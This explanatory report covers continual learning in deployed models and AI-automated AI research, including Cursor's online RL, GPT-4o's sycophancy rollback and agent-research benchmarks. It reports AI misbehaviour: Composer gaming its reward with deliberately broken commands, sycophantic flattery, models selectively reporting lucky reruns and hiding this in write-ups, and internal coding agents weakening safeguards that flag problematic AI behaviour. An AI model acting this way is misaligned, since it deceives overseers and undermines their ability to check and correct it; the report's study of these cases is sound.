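Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

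0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the most reward by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. A suggestion with a 40% chance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of -0.15. The real reward also depends on the size of the edit and whether it leads to further suggestions.

The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions per request as before. Nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

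A simpler method might achieve some of this. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a small separate model with 11 inputs to score each suggestion and hid those that scored below 15%. Jackson and colleagues preferred to train Tab itself because it already had a much richer representation of the code. They don't report how the two methods compare.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, has a harder job, since it reads files, runs commands and edits whole projects. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains it on use after release. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. It then runs its standard tests and releases the new version if nothing has got noticeably worse.

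| | Tab | Composer 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest update cycle | 1.5 to 2 hours | About 5 hours |
| Source of the reward | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Users' responses to the agent's work |
| Measured change | 21% fewer suggestions, 28% higher acceptance rate | Edits that stay in the code up 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups down 3.13%, waiting time down 10.3% |

Composer's gains are modest, but they were measured in an A/B test with real users. Cursor trains on live sessions mainly because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Models also sometimes detect that they are in a simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano describes a model that detected a fake environment and tried tricks to get a higher reward.

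### No general model yet

By early December 2026, no leading developer had publicly described a general model whose weights change as people use it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google instead release new versions every few weeks or months, and between releases their models rely on the conversation and on notes.

The models choose what to put in those notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model selects which strategy notes to carry forward as it plays a set of unfamiliar games. It tracked objects, rules and unfinished plans in its own compact notation, and its notes were more precise than those of other models. Such notes can make a model behave as if it had learned, even though its weights are fixed.

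Notes don't reliably help models improve with practice, though. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test in which models play an obscure board game repeatedly and can take notes between attempts. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that in July 2026, frontier models showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and scored far below expert humans. By October, GPT-6 Astra was getting perfect scores on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned. That success rate doesn't show whether Astra improved with practice or was better from the start.

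Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* tests twelve systems on 301 tasks, arranged so that earlier tasks can help with later ones. The top two systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed by GPT-5.4, simply keep earlier experience in the model's input. Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code came third; it gained as much from experience as the first-place system but cost 27% more. These are not the newest models, but the result suggests that a more elaborate system around a model doesn't automatically help it learn.

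### What a model loses when it learns

Forgetting is the best-known technical obstacle. Suppose a company predicts delivery times by multiplying the distance by a single weight. In its first city a kilometre takes two minutes, so training sets the weight to 2. The company then expands to a slower city, where a kilometre takes four minutes, and trains only on the new deliveries. The weight moves to 4, and every prediction for the first city is twice as long as it should be. A large network has room to store both answers, but training only on the second city does nothing to preserve the answer for the first.

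This happened to YouTube's version of Gemini. Tandon says that with enough training on the codes that stand for videos, the model lost the ability to speak English. His team didn't mind at first because it only needed recommendations, but viewers who want to discuss a recommendation need a model that can both recommend videos and speak English.

The usual remedy is to mix old examples into the new training, which requires keeping them. The manufacturer Bosch can't always keep them because its machines produce too much sensor data. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) tested continual learning on Bosch data that covered 25 product configurations over five years. These methods lowered cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning or a separate model for each configuration. So continual learning can clearly help a narrow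 predictor, where engineers know which old products the model still has to handle, but nobody has a complete list of what a general model should remember.

Some researchers think that forgetting is close to solved. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of RL, calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, so they have a commercial interest in being right. But they also have a serious argument for building such agents. The world is far more complicated than any agent or simulator, so whatever a model learned before release is an approximation that it must keep updating.

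### When users reward the wrong thing

A model could learn the wrong lessons even if it never forgot anything. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later.

OpenAI explained on 2 May that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. It believed these changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. People tend to like agreement, so they may rate an answer highly because it is pleasant rather than because it is right. Results from OpenAI's automatic tests and from a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI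 had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

The ratings were one of several changes, so the case doesn't prove that they alone caused the problem. Gwern had noted the general difficulty in a later addition to his essay, where he writes that human raters, especially ordinary users, easily fall for text that is fluent but wrong.

Models can also exploit gaps in how a company turns behaviour into rewards. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which Composer sent an invalid command to an outside program, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by deliberately sending broken commands when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Left alone, this would have made it edit less and less. Jackson and colleagues fixed both problems by changing the reward. They argue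 that cheating is harder to hide from live users, because people who need working code will complain when they don't get it. That seems right for code, but many of GPT-4o's live users liked its flattery.

Users could also mislead a model deliberately. If a few hundred accounts rewarded false claims about a rival's product, a model that learned from each account's feedback might start repeating those claims to everyone. Training on large batches of feedback makes this harder, but it also dilutes honest corrections from a single user.

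### Privacy and testing

A note about the accountant's company can stay in that company's account. If the correction instead changes weights that everyone shares, parts of it, such as a client's name or an unpublished sales figure, may appear in answers to people outside the company. Deleting a note takes seconds, but removing one fact from a network's weights is difficult, and the only sure way is to retrain without it. A developer could avoid the leak by giving each company its own changed copy of the model, but would then have to store and test many different models. Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations.

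Frequent updates make even a single model hard to test. At one update every five hours, a developer would release about 34 versions a week, so the results of a week-long safety evaluation would be about 34 versions out of date. Cursor can update this often because its test suites fit into the five-hour cycle. A general model also has to be tested for whether it helps with weapons, gives bad medical advice or deceives the people who oversee it, and these tests can take much longer. Small changes might each pass a quick test but add up to a change the developer would never have released all at once.

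The sycophancy case also shows one advantage of fixed weights. OpenAI could go back to a version it knew. If a million companies had each trained their own copy for six months, going back would have erased what those copies had learned.

### Patel's dilemma

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, used models' inability to learn on the job to argue against predictions that AI would soon match people at most work. Developers were spending heavily on RL to teach models particular skills before release, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that most of this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, human-level AI isn't close, because people don't need to practice using every program they might ever need.

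Patel's main example is a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook image-classification problem. Patel argues that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that every job contains hundreds of small tasks like this one. A company that had to build a training program for each task would do better to hire a person, who can learn from a few comments.

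He agreed that for browsers and other common software, teaching a skill once before release is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately, but he thought people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. He expected developers to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years.

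A reader's reply below the essay challenges the idea that each model has to learn for itself. A model trained with enough varied RL might become so good at working out unfamiliar situations and taking notes that it wouldn't need to change its weights. Copies of the model could also learn together by noticing which skills they lacked, building training tasks for those skills, and updating the shared model. Even if this took 1,000 times as much experience as a person needs, 20,000 copies collecting experience at once would learn a skill 20 times as fast as a person.

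The reply works best for skills that many customers need. Cursor already does something similar, though its staff build the training process and choose the rewards. The reply works less well for the biologist, because no laboratory has 20,000 copies of an AI looking at its slides. The biologist's AI would have to rely on notes and examples, and the board-game results from July suggest that these don't yet replace practice.

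Patel's inference from the developers' spending is weaker than his example. Surgeons train for years before they operate alone, but that doesn't mean they can't learn on the job. We would also expect developers to prepare models heavily if early mistakes have serious consequences and one round of training serves a billion users. Tests that give a model repeated attempts at the same task are better evidence of what models lack.

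### Feedback from people who decide

| Test | YouTube and Cursor | Leading general models |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system itself make the choice? | It chooses what to show or do; people set the reward and the amount of randomness | It can choose what to put in its notes, but not what changes its weights |
| Did it learn from results how to choose? | Yes, from users' responses | Not from use, except when the developer retrains it |
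| Does this beat a fixed rule or random choice at equal cost? | Random picks beat always showing the top videos, by 0.07%; no equal-cost test at Cursor | Unknown |
| Is it in ordinary use in leading systems? | Yes, in these products | No |

Cursor could fairly test the value of fresh data by training two copies of Composer with equal computation, one on fresh responses to its own work every five hours and the other on the same number of older sessions. Jackson and colleagues expect fresh data to work better, because old data make it easier for a model to push a behaviour past the point where it helps, but they don't publish that comparison.

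These products also fit the argument for agents poorly. Tab is a tool in Karnofsky's sense because it suggests an edit and the programmer decides whether to use it. YouTube viewers likewise decide what to click. Each decision takes a little time but also provides the reward. If Tab made every edit without asking, Cursor would lose its clearest signal of which edits people wanted and would have to infer it from what they later undid.

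## Designing the next system

People designed every training method described so far. They chose the shape of the networks, the number of attempts in a GRPO group, and the formula that turns errors into new weights. Gwern expected learned search to make these decisions better than people do.

A hyperparameter is a setting that developers fix before training, such as the number of layers. Gwern sees no difference in principle between choosing hyperparameters and choosing a network's whole structure. He argues that engineers already let programs tune a few numbers, and handle the rest by hand only because tuning programs struggle with so many options. He imagined the end point as a service where a customer uploads data and states how much money each error costs. A top-level network would then design a model for the job, weighing errors against the price of computing and using what it learned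 from thousands of earlier jobs.

### 12,800 networks for one classifier

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google built the best-known early version in 2016, in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. A small network called the controller generated a design one choice at a time, such as how many filters a layer has and which earlier layers feed into it. A program trained each design on small photos and measured its accuracy on photos left out of training. That accuracy was the controller's reward, so reinforcement learning made the choices behind good designs more likely. The search used 800 graphics processors and tried 12,800 designs. The best network got 3.65% of the test photos wrong, 0.09 percentage points less than the best earlier network of a similar type.

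Later searches gave larger gains. In 2019, Google's EfficientNet, which engineers scaled up from a design found by search, matched the best image classifier with about an eighth as many weights. So for image classifiers, which Gwern's list is about, automatic design did beat hand design for a while. It is less clear that learning produced the gains. Also in 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that picking designs at random did at least as well as ENAS, a leading RL method, on two standard tests. Much of the performance came from the set of options being searched, which people had written.

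Researchers tried to learn the update rule too. The simplest hand-written rule is:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The gradient measures how fast the error rises as the weight increases. Ordinary training multiplies the gradient by a learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight, so with a weight of 3, a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 2.8. A learned optimizer replaces the amount subtracted with the output of a small neural network, which takes recent gradients as input and can take longer steps when they have been steady. The most ambitious one, Google's VeLO (2022), took about 4,000 processor-months to train and could then train many kinds of network without tuning. But it did worse on long runs and on models with more than about 500 million weights, and today's language models are far larger.

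### What reached language models

Chollet forecast that automated search would replace the hand-made tricks of 2015 to 2019 by January 2029, but so far this looks wrong for language models. The leading ones are still transformers, which Google researchers designed by hand in 2017, and they use residual connections, a hand-made trick from 2015.

When developers have dropped a technique from those years, they have mostly replaced it with another human invention. AdamW, an update rule from 2017, long dominated the training of large language models. Meng and colleagues name Muon as a recent challenger. Muon came out of a contest in which people competed to train a small language model quickly, and Moonshot used a version of it for Kimi K2.

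Automated search did contribute a few parts. In 2017, Google researchers used it to look for a better activation function, the simple formula that each unit in a network applies to its input. They found Swish, which multiplies the input by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the input. Other researchers had already proposed the same formula by hand. In 2020 Noam Shazeer combined Swish with a gate, again by hand, and Meta's Llama models and many others now use the result. Shazeer could not explain why it worked and credited "divine benevolence". Google also found an update rule called Lion by searching over short programs. MosaicML trained its MPT-7B model with Lion, but it didn't displace AdamW.

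The main obstacle was the computation each trial required. Zoph and Le could train 12,800 small classifiers, but nobody can train that many frontier language models. Even if each trial used a ten-thousandth of the computation of the final training run, 12,800 trials would use 1.28 times as much as that run, and the best design at the smaller size might not be the best at full size. Developers instead train a few small models, fit a curve to how the error falls with size, and extrapolate. With so few trials, good initial guesses matter a great deal.

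### Karpathy's overnight loop

Zoph and Le's controller began by choosing more or less at random, whereas a language model has already read the research literature. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, which puts that knowledge into a very simple loop. A coding agent gets written instructions and one file of code that trains a small language model. It then repeats four steps:

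1. It thinks of a change and edits the file.
2. It trains the model for five minutes.
3. It reads the model's prediction error on text held back from training.
4. It keeps the change if the error fell and otherwise restores the old file.

The agent is not allowed to edit the code that computes the score. Every trial lasts five minutes, so a larger network that learns more from each example but runs more slowly gets no unfair advantage. The agent can run about 100 trials in a night.

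Karpathy left the loop running for about two days on nanochat, his small language-model project. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that lowered the error. These also worked on a larger model, where together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. Most were corrections to details. For example, the attention calculation lacked a multiplier and spread its weight too evenly, and some of AdamW's settings were wrong. Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand, so the agent found things an expert had missed, but he did not consider them novel research. They also saved less time than nanochat's switch to the human-designed ClimbMix, which had saved 27%.

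Keeping whatever scores better can mean keeping changes that don't help, because two runs of the same code end with slightly different errors. If none of a night's 100 changes has any effect, and chance moves the error with a standard deviation of 0.001, the best run will still have an error about 0.0025 below average. AutoData, which uses a similar loop to choose training text, trains four models for each proposal, and averaging four runs halves the noise from training.

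Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, keeps a collection of programs rather than a single one. A Gemini model reads some of the best programs, along with their scores, and writes variations for an automatic evaluator to score. One result made a calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, so that calculation must have taken only about 5% of the training time. Another result recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity by assigning jobs to machines more efficiently.

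Gwern had quoted a talk in which Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, proposed replacing heuristics with learning throughout computing, for example in job scheduling. The scheduler that AlphaEvolve found by automatic search is itself a heuristic, a short program that engineers can read and check and that looks much like something a person would have written.

DeepMind also tested whether the feedback mattered by running a version that always gave the model the original program instead of the best ones so far. This version did clearly worse on two mathematical problems, so responding to results worked better than starting over each time.

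### Inventing a method

Autoresearch and AlphaEvolve both start with a working program and a score a computer can calculate. Inventing a method also requires deciding which idea is worth pursuing, often weeks before the idea can be scored.

In autumn 2026, Epoch AI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could each invent a post-training technique that beat a strong baseline (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a recent method devised by humans that neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

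Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. After similar running times, and without the parts that broke the task's rules, it achieved 15%. The method seems to have come from others Sol already had access to. In Owen's longer report of the same title (2026), Fable 5 achieved 2%, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement.

Both models reran nearly identical training runs and reported the luckiest results, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. So a person has to check everything such an agent reports, which uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

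SDPO is a demanding comparison for the models because it is one published success, and no one knows how many human teams with the same budget would have found nothing comparable. But a shortage of ideas doesn't fully explain the result, because two models also struggled to carry out a known idea. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later, had apparently memorised details of SDPO, yet neither matched it. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so, and Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several failed experiments.

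In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose human answers were still unpublished, so the agents couldn't have memorised them. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they support the warning in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that most tests of automated AI research cover only narrow tasks with easily verified results.

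A broader test appeared on 2 December. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe 45 tasks from ten areas of AI development, to which about 60 researchers contributed. Each task starts from a working baseline, and an agent's score is the share of the gap between that baseline and a perfect result that it closes:

score = (agent's result − baseline) / (perfect result − baseline)

On one task, the baseline solves 11% of the problems, so an agent that solves 74% closes 63 of the remaining 89 percentage points, or 71% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Averaged over all tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7% of the gap and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On the pretraining tasks, no model closed more than 6.2% of the gap on average.

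That low figure may exaggerate the weakness. For tasks scored by prediction error, a perfect result is zero, which no model can reach on real text because the next word isn't always predictable. If a baseline's error were 3.0, cutting it to 2.8 would close less than 7% of the gap, but pretraining researchers would consider that a large improvement. The scores also compare Astra with a perfect result, not with a human researcher, so 29.7% doesn't mean that it does 30% of what a human researcher could do.

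Agents may also run out of improvements they can find. If an agent can recognise only 20 of the 100 possible improvements to a program, doubling its running time mostly turns up the same 20. METR saw signs of this in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. With two hours for each task, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours the humans scored twice as high as the agents. Today's agents are much better, and the point at which humans overtake them has probably moved, but a quick early gain is still weak evidence of what an agent will achieve after a month.

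### The view from inside the companies

Developers' own figures cover agents' work on real research, but they are hard to compare. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. The estimates count only work that agents finished without help. Agents still do far better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand to agents, so some of the increase may come from better delegation.

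Agents do little of the planning. In September, OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty AI research tasks, and high-level planning made up a minimal share. But the share is measured in tokens, which understates planning, since a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of tokens. Interviews are better evidence of who supplies the ideas. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key pretraining insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about agents' poor research judgement, though one had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

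Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and documents and grouped them into 378 narrow types. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was from 0 to 5.

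"Leading" a task means doing most of it from a broad request while a person supervises. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. No type of work reached level 5, where AI needs no human involvement, but Claude at least collaborated with people on over 90% of the total work. Claude rated its own contribution, so the ratings deserve some caution, but a constant bias couldn't easily explain such a large rise from February to August.

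METR spent 11 weeks examining whether this help makes Anthropic's models improve faster. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). On the simplest reading, the models would have improved at about 1.2 times the historical rate without AI assistance.

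The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

By Amdahl's law, if Claude had done its 26% of the work instantly and changed nothing else, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. This suggests that most of a near-doubling of research speed would come from work that people and Claude share, or from work that nobody would have done without Claude.

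### Two kinds of search, four tests

| Test | RL-driven search from 2016 | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system itself make the choice? | Yes, from a menu that people wrote | Yes for each change; people choose the goal and what to adopt |
| Did it learn from results how to choose? | Yes; each trial changed the controller's weights | Partly; general training taught it to code, and during a search it only reads earlier scores |
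| Does this beat a fixed rule or random choice at equal cost? | Sometimes no better than random search | Yes for AlphaEvolve on two maths problems; AutoData roughly tied with random data at the largest size |
| Is it in ordinary use in leading systems? | Only in a few parts, such as Swish | Yes for tuning, debugging and running experiments; rarely for inventing methods |

Gwern was right that automated search would improve AI systems, but it took a different form from the one he described. He expected a specialised system that learned to design networks by designing thousands of them. The agents of 2026 learned mostly from human text and general RL, and they propose changes that human researchers would recognise. Autoresearch beat a design that an expert had tuned by hand, which fits his prediction. A stricter test would compare the agent with an ordinary tuning program given the same number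 of five-minute trials and the same settings to adjust.

### Who gets the improvement

A model that improved itself would become better at making the next improvement. In Autoresearch, the agent improves a much smaller model while its own weights stay the same, so it doesn't get better in this way. AlphaEvolve comes closer to improving itself, since it runs on Gemini and made training Gemini faster, but the benefit goes to later Gemini models. Codex's contribution to GPT-6.2 Astra is closer still, because the new model can run in Codex and help with the one after it. People still decide whether to train and release each successor.

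Researchers call this cycle recursive self-improvement, and its effect depends on whether the gains shrink. Suppose one generation makes research 10% faster, and each later generation adds half as much as the one before (5%, 2.5% and so on). Research then never gets more than about 21% faster in total. If each generation adds at least as much as the last, research keeps getting faster until something else runs short, such as computing power or time for experiments. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

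The difference between an AI improving itself and building a successor also matters for tool AI. Agents can design a model that only answers questions, as autoresearch's agent did when it improved nanochat. A company could therefore sell a tool and still get most of the benefit of automated design by using agents in its own laboratory. Gwern lists this as a problem with tool AI, because the AI that builds a safe tool may itself be dangerous. In a mild case of this, OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.
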